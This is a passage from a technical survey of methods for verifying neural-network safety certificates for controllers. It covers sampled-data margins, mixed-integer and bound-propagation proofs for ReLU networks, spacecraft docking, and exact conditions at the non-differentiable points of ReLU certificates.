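The last method relaxes the requirements more than the others. It requires only that B stay at or below 0 throughout the period, even if the continuous-time inequality does not always hold. If the second derivative of B is at most M, then B stays below a parabola with the same value and slope at the sample, and a margin of MT/2 keeps that parabola at or below 0 for the whole period T.

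In the running example, the Lie derivative of x² − 1 is 2x² + 2xu, which changes by at most 8 per unit of x. A drift of 0.3 therefore requires a margin of at least 2.4. The controller provides only 2 at the boundary, so the second method in the table fails. The second derivative of B is at most about 31, so the last method requires a margin of only about 1.5 and succeeds. Both methods are cautious because they allow for any input between −2 and 2. With the input the network actually chose, the drift reduced the margin by only 0.42.

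A larger margin also keeps the system further from the boundary, so it can't use a strip of the safe region. Breeden and colleagues show that with the last method, the strip's width shrinks with the square of the sampling period, so sampling ten times faster makes it a hundred times thinner. With the Lipschitz methods, sampling ten times faster makes it only about ten times thinner once the period is short. In a simulated corridor 0.3 units wide, only the controllers based on the second derivative got the unicycle through.

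If the unsafe states are some distance away, a designer can instead accept a slightly larger invariant set. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, the larger set is invariant when the error from holding the input is small enough. Evaluating the network also takes time, which delays the input further. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) extends the barrier conditions to include this delay.

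### A timer, or an exact model of one step

The hybrid conditions can also describe the sampled loop without any margin. Add two state variables, the held input u and a timer τ. Between samples x' = x + u, u' = 0 and τ' = 1, with the domain τ ≤ 0.1. When τ reaches 0.1, the reset sets u to −2x and τ to 0. The certificate can now depend on how old the input is. Let r = 0.1 − τ be the time left, and let

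P = eʳx + (eʳ − 1)u.

P is the system's state at the next sample, so it stays constant between samples. At a sample, P equals x, and the reset changes it to 0.895x. The function B = P² − 1 therefore never increases. If the domain also limits u to [−4, 4], then |P| is at least 1.78 whenever |x| ≥ 2, so B is positive on the unsafe states. B is negative on the initial states, where |P| is at most 0.45.

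The timer can also model irregular sampling if the guard is allowed to open before τ reaches its limit. But adding the timer enlarges the state space, which slows the verifier. The steered car, for example, would have four state variables instead of two.

The remaining option is to treat the sampled loop as a discrete-time system, using a formula for one step that is exact or comes with an error bound. For the example with T = 0.1, the exact next state is 1.105x + 0.105u, or 0.895x with the network's input, and |x| − 1 is a certificate. The straight-line approximation x + T(x + u) gave 0.9x, which is close. For T = 1.2, however, it gives −0.2x, so |x| − 1 would appear to prove the system safe, although the real system becomes unsafe after five samples.

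Even an exact step formula describes only the sampling instants. A point that circles the origin once per period is in the same place at every sample, so a discrete-time proof would miss an unsafe region on the other side of the circle. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) handles this by limiting how much B may rise from one sample to the next and tightening that limit by a buffer to account for the motion in between. The running example needs no buffer, because x moves in one direction throughout each hold and so stays between its two sampled values.

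## ReLU networks in discrete time: mixed-integer programs and bound propagation

In discrete time, a formula gives the state at the next step, so the barrier conditions contain no derivative and B needs no gradient. A plain ReLU network can therefore serve as the certificate, which FOSSIL's continuous-time method did not allow. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and its output on each region is a linear function plus a constant. Composing piecewise-linear functions gives another piecewise-linear function. So if the plant is linear or piecewise linear, and the controller and B are ReLU networks, then B(F(x)), the value of B after one step from x, is a piecewise-linear function of x.

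This allows two methods of proof. A mixed-integer program represents the function exactly and computes its maximum. Bound propagation computes a guaranteed upper bound on that maximum. It takes much less computation, but the bound may be too high to prove anything.

### The invariance condition as an optimisation problem

Consecution, the invariance condition, requires B(F(x)) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) ≤ 0. It holds exactly when the following problem has a maximum of at most 0:

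maximise B(F(x)) over all states x in the region with B(x) ≤ 0.

The linear parts of the problem fit into a linear program as they are, but each ReLU needs an encoding. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u (in this section u is an upper bound, not the control input). Then y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when some number a, either 0 or 1, satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

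With a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. With a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. The binary variable a therefore indicates whether the neuron is active. A linear program in which some variables must be integers is called a mixed-integer program, and general optimisers such as Gurobi solve such programs.

In the running example, the next state is

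F(x) = 1.1x − 0.2 ReLU(x) + 0.2 ReLU(−x),

which equals 0.9x, and B = |x| − 1 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1. The program has four ReLUs, because B(F(x)) needs ReLU(F(x)) and ReLU(−F(x)) as well. Its maximum is −0.1, at x = 1 and x = −1, which proves consecution. If the maximum were positive, the state that attains it would be a real counterexample, because the encoding is exact.

### Why tight bounds matter

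The solver first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For each neuron, this relaxation allows every point (z, y) in the triangle between the graph of the ReLU and the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). At z = 0, where the true output is 0, the relaxation allows outputs up to −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 for bounds of ±1 and 50 for bounds of ±100.

If the relaxed maximum is at most 0, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks an undecided neuron, sets its variable a to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and repeats the procedure on both. With N undecided neurons there can be 2ᴺ subproblems. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-complete, so probably no method avoids exponential time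 in every case.

When a neuron's bounds have the same sign, the neuron is always active or always inactive and needs no binary variable. For the other neurons, tighter bounds shrink the triangle, which brings the relaxed maximum closer to the true one. In the example with |x| ≤ 1, crude bounds of ±1.3 on the next state give a relaxed maximum of 0.3, so the solver has to branch. If it first maximises and minimises the next state in the relaxed program, it obtains bounds of ±0.9. These lower the relaxed maximum to −0.1, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

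### Interval bounds and linear bounds

Interval propagation applies dReal's interval arithmetic to the network one operation at a time. For states from 0 to 1 in the example, 1.1x lies between 0 and 1.1, −0.2 ReLU(x) lies between −0.2 and 0, and ReLU(−x) is 0. The next state therefore lies between −0.2 and 1.1, so ReLU(F(x)) is at most 1.1 and ReLU(−F(x)) is at most 0.2. Adding these bounds and subtracting 1 gives an upper bound of 0.3 on B after the step, which is inconclusive.

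The true maximum is −0.1. As in the dReal example, the bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats related terms as independent. Here it allows ReLU(F(x)) and ReLU(−F(x)) to be positive at the same time.

Splitting the interval at 0.5 makes the bound tight enough. From 0 to 0.5, the upper bound on B is −0.35. From 0.5 to 1, the next state lies between 0.35 and 1, so the upper bound is 0. Both bounds are at most 0, which proves the condition for all states from 0 to 1. By symmetry, the condition also holds for the negative states.

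Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines:

- if l ≥ 0, both lines are y = z;
- if u ≤ 0, both lines are y = 0;
- otherwise the upper line is y = u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is y = αz for any α from 0 to 1.

The computation then runs backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. Repeating this layer by layer leaves one linear function of x, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. The same procedure, applied to the part of the network before a hidden neuron, gives that neuron's bounds l and u.

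On the interval from 0 to 1, every neuron in the example has a fixed sign, so the bounding lines are exact. The next state is 0.9x, and B after the step is 0.9x − 1. Its upper bound is −0.1, so one pass is enough to verify the whole interval.

For x from −1 to 1, all four neurons can change sign, and the bound depends on the slope α of the lower lines. If the two neurons at x have the same α, the next state lies within ±(1.1 − 0.2α), and B after the step is at most 0.1 − 0.2α. A slope of 0 gives 0.1, which is inconclusive, but a slope of 1 gives −0.1, which proves the condition for all states in the set at once.

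| States | True maximum of B after one step | Interval bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.55 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| −1 to 1 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 with α = 0, −0.1 with α = 1 |

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN improves these slopes, the "alpha" in its name, by gradient ascent. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can slow verification but cannot produce a false proof. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can run many passes in parallel.

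### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem and bounds each part separately. Splitting the box of states tightens every relaxation and fixes the sign of more neurons. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut the side whose length times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest, because that side's variable contributes most to the bound's spread.

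alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at a time. It first looks for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points, since one violation makes further work pointless. It then tries a single pass of bounds over the whole box, and only if that fails does it begin to split. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, when the time runs out, "unknown".

As with dReal, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The alternative is to split on neurons, as a mixed-integer solver does, assuming z ≥ 0 in one branch and z ≤ 0 in the other. The "beta" in the tool's name refers to the multipliers that add these assumptions to the linear bounds. Neuron splitting can settle every case without dividing the state space into boxes, but in the worst case the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

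The two methods can be combined. For smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN solves mixed-integer programs using the bounds l and u from its own linear propagation, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### From an implication to a check over a box

alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, but the set where B ≤ 0 can have any shape. Checking the step condition at every state in a surrounding box would demand more than safety requires. Li and colleagues instead rewrite such implications as disjunctions. For the barrier condition, every state x in the box must satisfy

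B(x) > 0 or B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

The verifier bounds both expressions on each sub-box and discards the sub-box once one alternative holds throughout it. In the running example on the box from −3 to 3, the second alternative holds from 0 to 1.05, where B after the step is at most −0.055, and the first holds from 1.05 to 3. Neither alternative holds throughout a sub-box from 1 to 1.2, since B is 0 at x = 1 and a step from 1.2 leads to B = 0.08, so the verifier would have to split it.

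A sub-box that straddles the boundary can pass only through the second alternative, so B must also be at most 0 after a step from states slightly outside the invariant set. In the example, this holds up to |x| = 1.11. Without a margin at the boundary, the splitting might never end.

The next state must also stay inside the box. Otherwise the system could step outside it to a state where B is negative but no one has checked the following step. Li and colleagues add this requirement to the second alternative in their discrete-time stability condition, which has the same form. Their barrier example is in continuous time, where the verifier must also bound the gradient of B.

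### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues used these ideas to verify a controller for a 12 kg spacecraft that docks with another in orbit. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, relative to the target. The controller chooses two thrust forces, each between −1 and 1 newton. The standard equations for relative motion near a circular orbit are linear, so the state after one step has an exact linear formula. The thrust limits are piecewise linear.

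The craft must reach a square with 0.7 m sides around the target. On the way, its speed may not exceed 0.2 m/s plus 0.002054 m/s for each metre of distance from the target. It must also stay inside a square that extends 1 m beyond the starting square on every side.

The certificate V is a discrete-time version of Fossil 2.0's reach-while-avoid certificate. It must satisfy three conditions:

1. V ≤ 1 on the initial states;
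2. V ≥ 1.00001 on the unsafe states;
3. from every state outside the goal with V ≤ 1, V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ in one step.

B = V − 1 is then a barrier function in the usual sense until docking. As with Fossil 2.0, the steady decrease of V also guarantees that docking eventually happens. If V never drops below −10, the guaranteed limit is 110 million steps, whereas simulated controllers with at least 16 neurons per layer docked after 50 to 59 steps on average.

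The controller has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and the certificate has two of 30. Condition 3 involves the controller once and the certificate twice, so one query contains 160 ReLUs and up to about 10⁴⁸ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Mandal and colleagues gave the queries to Marabou, a complete verifier for piecewise-linear networks, with Gurobi as its back end. They trained the controller and certificate together in a CEGIS loop like FOSSIL's.

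They had also considered proofs without a certificate. Following the system step by step requires a copy of the controller for each step, or about 2,000 ReLUs for a 50-step run. Induction over several steps kept producing counterexamples near the coordinate axes, where the craft needs complicated manoeuvres to approach the target. Dividing the state space into cells and checking which cells lead to which also failed, because slow motion near the docking region created apparent cycles.

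#### Fixing known values and chaining certificates

Training a certificate directly rarely worked. The first improvement was a filter that sets V to −10 in the goal and to 1.2 on unsafe states, and uses the network everywhere else. Condition 2 then holds by construction. Condition 3 requires checking that every step from a state with V ≤ 1 avoids the unsafe set and either lowers V enough or reaches the goal.

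The second improvement was a chain of controllers. The first brings the craft to the goal from a small square. The next starts from a larger square and only has to reach the set that the first certificate proved safe, where the first controller takes over. Each later proof uses the previous certificate to describe its goal and does not need the rest of the chain.

The table shows how many of five training runs produced a verified pair within 12 hours. The craft starts at rest in a square around the target.

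| Start, metres from target along each axis | Plain certificate | With filter | Chain: stages | Chain: successful runs | Chain: mean total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 1 | 5 | – | – | – |
| up to 2 | 0 | 5 | – | – | – |
| up to 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9,421 |
| up to 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6,374 |
| up to 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 9,884 |
| up to 8 | – | – | 4 | 5 | 22,623 |
| up to 11 | – | – | 5 | 5 | 27,860 |

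The fastest run for the largest square took 5.7 hours in total. These totals count only the quickest of the five runs at each earlier stage, so all the runs together used several times more computing time. Even so, chaining extends the method well beyond what one small certificate could cover.

Mandal and colleagues also made the task easier to verify. They started initial training 5 m from the target instead of the original benchmark's 150 m, replaced its layers of 256 tanh neurons with layers of 20 ReLU neurons, and changed the reward to discourage spiral paths. In simulation, almost any network docked successfully, but not all of them reliably obeyed the speed limit. Before the verification loop, the success rate for safety was 100% with two layers of 64 neurons and 5% with two layers of 32. The guarantee therefore applies to a small controller trained for the proof, and only at the sampling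 instants.

### What a nonlinear plant costs

The nonlinear part of the docking problem is the speed limit, which contains two Euclidean lengths. Mandal and colleagues bound each length above and below with piecewise-linear functions. The lower bound is the largest projection of the vector onto N evenly spaced directions, and dividing it by cos(π/N) gives the upper bound. They keep the proof sound by treating every state that might exceed the speed limit as unsafe.

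Using this upper bound makes the safe region smaller. With 8 directions the bound can be 8% too high, so some states near the target count as unsafe at 0.185 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. With 16 directions the error falls to 2%, but the verifier has more cases to check.

Nonlinear terms in the plant can be handled the same way. On a stretch of width w radians where the sine curve bends only one way, a chord and a parallel tangent enclose it with a gap of at most w²/8. Covering −90 to 90 degrees with a gap of 0.001 takes about 36 pieces, and a mixed-integer program needs extra binary variables to choose among them. The remaining gap acts as a disturbance, like the approximation error ε in the sum-of-squares proofs. The running example tolerates an error of up to 0.1 in each step, since B is at most −0.1 after the step.

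Bound propagation does not need a fixed set of pieces. alpha-beta-CROWN has linear enclosures for sine, tanh, products and other operations, and these tighten whenever it splits a box. For a product of two variables, the larger of the two standard lower bounds is below the true value by at most a quarter of the box's area. Greater accuracy therefore requires more boxes instead of more binary variables. With either method, a nonlinear plant usually has no exact formula for one time step, so the margin must also cover the error from approximating that step.

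Another option is to train a ReLU network to imitate the plant. The team behind alpha-beta-CROWN did this for a quadrotor with six state variables in LSNC-ReLU, a stability benchmark. At the 2025 competition, their tool proved 68 of the 80 cases and refuted the other 12. As with any fitted model, the proofs apply to the quadrotor's own equations only if the model's error is bounded.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

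Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best general verifiers are converging on the design described above, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2025 competition and solved all 12 instances of cersyve, a benchmark of neural safety certificates. A newer technique, Clip-and-Verify, discards the parts of a box that cannot contain a violation. Its developers report that it can cut the number of subproblems and the running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions.

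Linear bounds have also changed training. They are differentiable in the network's weights, so a learner can use them directly in its loss. Li and colleagues' method divides the state space into boxes, penalises every box whose bound fails to prove the condition, and splits the boxes that remain difficult. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, the resulting model took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

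*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses the same docking plant but also requires safety between samples, which the 2024 proof did not. It adds the two held thrust values to the four state variables, which gives a linear system with a constant 6 × 6 matrix. The matrix exponential then gives the state at any moment while the thrust is held, and the method encloses the motion over short time segments.

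Another limit is that a certificate covers only the obstacles known during training. When a new obstacle appears, Lv and colleagues keep the old controller and certificate everywhere except in a box around the obstacle. Inside the box, they first try to repair the certificate alone by linear programming. If that fails, they also adjust the controller, and as a last resort they retrain both locally.

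As with the docking chain, the proof depends on a condition at the handover. When the system enters or leaves the box, the new function's value must be at most a fixed fraction of the old one's, so if B ≤ 0 before the switch, it still holds afterwards. On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the repair always succeeded, within tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair was on average 17.3 times faster. The repaired controllers' reward was 16.2% lower than that of the originals.

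## ReLU certificates in continuous time: the points with no derivative

In continuous time, the barrier condition needs the gradient of B, but a ReLU network can have a kink, where the gradient doesn't exist, wherever one of its neurons switches on or off. FOSSIL avoids kinks by using smooth activations, but a verifier can use the fact that a ReLU network is linear between kinks. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, trained certificates with two layers of 32 neurons for the Darboux model. They verified the ReLU certificate in 15 seconds, while dReal and Z3 could not finish checking the sigmoid and tanh versions in three hours.

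A test that checks the Lie derivative everywhere except at the kinks can accept a false certificate, even though the kinks occupy zero volume in the state space.

### A certificate that fails at a corner

Zhang and colleagues give an example with two states and one unlimited input:

x₁' = x₁ + u, x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂.

The safe region is the disc of radius 3 around the origin. The proposed control barrier function is B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, a ReLU network with four neurons. The set B ≤ 0 is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1).

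On the diamond's upper right edge, the gradient of B is (1, 1), so B changes at the rate u + 5x₂. Any input of −5x₂ or lower keeps B from rising. On the upper left edge, the gradient is (−1, 1) and the rate is −u − 2x₁ + 5x₂, so a large enough positive input keeps B from rising. The lower edges are similar. B therefore passes the test at every boundary point where it has a gradient.

At the top corner, (0, 1), the velocity is (u, 5). |x₁| grows at the rate |u| whatever the sign of u, so B rises at the rate |u| + 5. Close to the corner, the right edge needs an input of about −5 or lower and the left edge needs about 5 or higher, so no input satisfies both.

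The system is unsafe from some states inside the diamond, such as (0, 0.7), where B = −0.3. Within the disc, x₁ is at most 3, so x₂' is at least 5x₂ − 3. This lower bound starts at 0.5 and grows, so the state leaves the disc within 0.64 units of time, whatever the input.

### Nagumo's theorem without gradients

The general form of Nagumo's theorem does not need a gradient. If the differential equation has unique solutions, a closed set is invariant exactly when the velocity at every boundary point lies in the set's tangent cone at that point. The tangent cone consists of the directions that stay in the set to first order, meaning that a point moving in such a direction for a short time t ends up at a distance from the set that is negligible compared with t.

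On an edge of the diamond, away from the corners, the tangent cone is the half-plane of directions that point inwards or along the edge. At the top corner, it is the narrower wedge of directions (v₁, v₂) with v₂ ≤ −|v₁|. The velocity (u, 5) points upwards for every u, so it is never in the wedge.

For a ReLU certificate, the tangent cone follows from the network's weights. B has a constant gradient w in each of the network's linear regions. Zhang and colleagues use this to derive an exact condition. For every boundary point x, there must be a linear region touching x and an admissible input u such that

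1. the motion does not leave the region through any of its faces that contain x;
2. w·p(x, u) ≤ 0, so B does not rise in that region.

Inside a region, only the second requirement applies, which is the usual Lie derivative test. At (0, 1), two regions meet. Moving into the right one requires u ≥ 0, but B rises there unless u ≤ −5. Moving into the left one requires u ≤ 0, but B rises there unless u ≥ 5. The diamond therefore fails the condition.

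A kink is not a problem if the same input works for all the regions that meet there. Zhang and colleagues trained another certificate for the same plant and report that it passed their verification. Its boundary has a kink at about (−0.19, 2.91), where four regions meet, and a sufficiently negative input lowers B in all four.

However, this certificate cannot be valid in the setting they describe. The set B ≤ 0 lies inside the disc, so x₁ is at most 3 at the set's highest point, the one with the largest x₂. If x₂ is above 0.6 there, then x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂ is positive for every input, and the state moves up and out of the set. A valid set must therefore stay at or below x₂ = 0.6, but this one reaches at least 2.91. The numerical solver may have caused the error. Ren and colleagues point out that the method is reliable only if the solver finds the true optimum of every nonlinear program, which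 it often does not.

### Searching the regions on the boundary

Few combinations of active and inactive neurons correspond to regions that meet the boundary. Zhang and colleagues find these in three steps:

1. Divide the state space into boxes, compute bounds on B over each box, and keep the boxes where B could be 0.
2. In each remaining box, use interval bounds to find the neurons that can switch, and list their combinations. A linear program discards each combination whose region does not meet the boundary.
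3. Check the condition inside each remaining region, then at each intersection of regions.

The third step must show that every boundary state has a suitable input. For a given state and region, the requirements on u are linear inequalities. By Farkas's lemma, such inequalities have no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights, gives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The solver can therefore look for a state with no suitable input by searching for the state and these weights together, without quantifying over inputs.

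If the input u is unlimited, the check inside a region only has to consider states where u has no effect on B. The diamond has no such states, so all its regions pass, and the error shows up only in the check of the intersections.

For the Darboux model, this method verified a certificate with one layer of 1,024 neurons in 108 seconds, while dReal exceeded its three-hour limit with 64 neurons. For a three-state model of an aircraft avoiding a tree, verifying a certificate with two layers of 64 neurons took 3.3 hours, all but 18 seconds of which was spent listing the regions. For a spacecraft with six states, verifying the largest network, which had 207,405 regions, took 3.9 hours.

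The method also accepts certificates that a check with a fixed controller would reject. In the aircraft example, dReal rejected a certificate with 32 neurons because the given controller made B rise at a rate of 1.30 at a state near the boundary. With no input, B would have fallen slightly there. The certificate is still usable with a safety filter that overrides the controller when necessary. But the filter may change the control input abruptly at a kink, and Nagumo's theorem then applies only if the closed loop still has unique solutions.

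### SEEV: training for fewer regions

Since most of the time goes into listing regions, *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to have fewer of them on the boundary. It groups the training samples where B is close to 0 into clusters, and an extra loss term penalises differences within each cluster between the samples' activation patterns, which are lists of ones and zeros marking each neuron as active or inactive. These lists have no useful gradient, so the loss replaces each entry with a steep sigmoid.

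The table shows how many regions lay on the boundary for different weights of this penalty.

| System | Hidden layers | No penalty | Weight 10 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 3 states | 4 of 16 neurons | 156 | 147 | 64 |
| Spacecraft, 6 states | 2 of 8 | 2,868 | 1,559 | 418 |
| Spacecraft, 6 states | 4 of 8 | 6,371 | 3,055 | 627 |
| Spacecraft, 6 states | 2 of 16 | timed out | 68,783 | 13,930 |

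For the two spacecraft networks with 8 neurons per layer, the certified set covered as much of the safe region as before. But on one aircraft network, the strongest penalty reduced coverage by about 6% while cutting the number of regions from 40 to 13.

SEEV also changes the search to avoid covering the state space with boxes, which becomes impractical in high dimensions. It starts with a safe and an unsafe sample and bisects the line between them until it finds a region on the boundary. It then flips one neuron at a time and uses linear programs to test whether the neighbouring region is also on the boundary. For an eight-state system with four layers of 16 neurons, SEEV took 22 seconds, while the 2023 method did not finish in three hours.

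At intersections, SEEV tries simple sufficient tests before solving a nonlinear program. For example, if B falls under zero input in every region at the intersection, then zero input is suitable. These tests settled most cases, and intersections took measurable time only in the spacecraft runs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, SEEV adds it to the training data, as FOSSIL does.

### A condition without intersections

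In November 2025, Ren and colleagues published a simpler exact condition for a closed loop x' = f(x) with a fixed controller. In each full-dimensional linear region that the boundary properly crosses, it requires

w·f(x) ≤ 0 at every boundary point x in the region, including points on the region's own edges.

"Properly" means that the boundary passes through the inside of the region or runs along a whole face, rather than only touching it at a corner, for example. The inequality does not have to be strict. For smooth functions, "at most 0" was too weak because the gradient can vanish on the boundary, as it does for x³. Here the gradient w cannot be 0, because B would then be 0 throughout the region, and Ren and colleagues assume that this never happens.

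The new condition reduces the number of checks needed where regions intersect. If n regions meet at a point, the 2023 method may have to check all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them. For ten regions that is 1,023 checks, whereas the new condition needs at most ten.

The intersections need no separate check because f is continuous. Take B = min(x₁, x₂), which is a ReLU network because it equals x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The set B ≤ 0 contains every state with at least one coordinate at or below 0, so it has an inward-pointing corner at the origin. A velocity of (1, −1) at the origin leads into the set, and Nagumo's theorem allows it there. By continuity, the velocity is almost the same at the nearby boundary point (0, 0.001), where moving right leads out of the set. Both points belong to the region with gradient (1, 0), and that region's requirement, f₁ ≤ 0, fails at both.

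The 2023 condition uses the Bouligand tangent cone, which contains every direction tangent to the set at the point itself. Ren and colleagues use the Clarke tangent cone, which contains only the directions that remain tangent at nearby points of the set. The Clarke cone can be smaller at a single corner, but by a known theorem, checking the whole boundary gives the same answer with either cone.

This argument assumes a continuous closed loop, so the new condition does not replace the 2023 one for control barrier functions. The new condition still rejects the diamond for any continuous controller, because at (0, 1) one region would require an input of at most −5 and the other an input of at least 5.

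Because the condition is exact, one boundary state that violates it refutes the certificate. Their software searches outwards from a first region, much as SEEV does, and then checks each region it finds. For a linear system, each check is a linear program. For a nonlinear one, an optimiser looks for a violation, and if it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

### Results on four systems

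Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates, which they trained with nnbarrier's method. They proved 17 and refuted 7. The table shows a selection.

| System | States | Hidden neurons | Regions on boundary | Time (s) | Result | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 | 146 | 95 | valid | valid, 528 s |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96 + 96 | 348 | 774 | false | unknown, 1,645 s |
| Complex | 3 | 64 | 1,109 | 92 | valid | unknown, 698 s |
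| Complex | 3 | 96 + 96 | 15,558 | 19,686 | valid | out of memory |
| Linear4d | 4 | 16 + 16 | 2,699 | 525 | false | unknown, 2,244 s |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24 + 24 | 11,522 | 22,571 | false | out of memory |
| Decay | 6 | 8 + 8 | 687 | 348 | valid | unknown, 4,381 s |
| Decay | 6 | 12 + 12 | 7,728 | 31,113 | false | out of memory |

The 2023 method proved five certificates, all for Arch3, and was faster in only one of the 24 cases. Ren and colleagues did not compare their method with SEEV, so some of the speed-up may come from the search rather than the new condition. Listing the regions is still the bottleneck, taking all but 13 seconds of the 8.6 hours in the last row.

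A system can be safe even if a certificate for it is refuted. All four systems in the experiments start within 0.2 of the origin, and the unsafe states lie within 1 of the point whose coordinates are all 3. The function |x|² − 4, where |x| is the distance from the origin, is a valid certificate for all four. None of the systems has a controller. The experiments therefore test how well the verifier handles large networks, not whether it can certify difficult systems.

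The method also assumes that the candidate's set B ≤ 0 is regular, meaning that B is 0 exactly on the set's boundary and that the set has no thin parts without an interior. ReLU networks can easily violate this. For example, ReLU(|x| − 1) is 0 on the whole interval from −1 to 1.

The boundary must also be connected, or the search can miss part of it. With B = |x| − 1 in one dimension, the boundary is the two points 1 and −1, and a search that starts at 1 never reaches −1. For the system x' = −1, it would find that B falls at 1 but miss that the state leaves the set at −1.

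### The dispute over the step-function derivative

Other verifiers treat the derivative of ReLU as a step function, 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, then apply the barrier condition for smooth functions. Ren and colleagues criticise two such methods, the mixed-integer method of Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022) and the bound propagation in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). They object that the theorem behind the smooth condition requires B to have a continuous gradient, and choosing a value for the step function at 0 does not make the gradient continuous.

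The network B = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is a simple example that supports the objection. It computes x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, the step rule gives a slope of 0 if the step function is 0 there, and a slope of 2 if it is 1. With a slope of 0, a test that only requires B's computed rate of change there to be at most 0 accepts B for the system x' = 1, even though this system moves from −1 through 0 to any unsafe state on the right.

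When the controller is fixed, a verifier is sound if it considers both the active and inactive states of every neuron whose input is exactly 0. Just after a state leaves a boundary point x in the direction f(x), it is in one of the regions that touch x, and B changes at the rate w·f(x), where w is the gradient of B in that region. If this rate is at most 0 for every such region, f(x) lies in the tangent cone and Nagumo's theorem applies. The usual mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU does this, because it allows the neuron to be either active or inactive when its input is exactly 0. The verifier may raise false alarms, however, since some combinations of active and inactive neurons may not correspond to any real region.

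For a control barrier function, the verifier must also check gradients between those of the neighbouring regions. At the top of the diamond, the gradients (1, 1) and (−1, 1) each have a suitable input, but their average, (0, 1), has none, because the rate is then 5 for every u. A verifier whose bounds let each undecided derivative take any value from 0 to 1 includes this average and so rejects the diamond. If every gradient within the bounds has a suitable input, and the admissible inputs form a closed, bounded and convex set, a minimax theorem guarantees that one input works for all the gradients. The objection therefore applies more to the published justification than to the verdicts, and Ren and colleagues give no example of a false certificate that either method accepted.

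## Smooth networks in continuous time: bounding the gradient

A certificate made of tanh neurons has no kinks, so the ordinary Lie derivative condition applies everywhere. But its gradient and the motion both vary with the state, and the verifier has to bound their product. dReal can do this, but slowly. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) instead bound every part of the product above and below by linear functions of the state.

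They verify control barrier functions. At every state in the region, either B(x) > 0 or some admissible input u must satisfy

∇B(x)·p(x, u) + B(x) ≤ 0.

This is the usual control barrier condition with α(B) = B. A violation inside the set refutes only this inequality, since the same function might satisfy the condition with α(B) = 2B, unless the violation lies exactly where B = 0.

### The gradient as a product of matrices

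A certificate with two hidden layers has the form

B(x) = W₃ tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

and by the chain rule its gradient is

∇B(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices whose entries are the slopes of the neurons, 1 − tanh²(z), where z is the neuron's input. The weights are constants, so only these slopes vary with the state.

The slope of tanh is a bell-shaped function of z that falls from 1 at z = 0 towards 0 on both sides, with inflection points at about z = ±0.66. Vertovec and colleagues bound this function directly, as does *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), which deals with stability. Combining separate bounds for tanh and squaring would also work, but each step would add slack. On an interval with no inflection point inside it, the curve lies between a chord and the tangent parallel to it. For z between 0 and 0.5,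 the slope falls from 1 to 0.79, so an interval bound is 0.21 wide, while the strip between the two lines is only about 0.05 thick.

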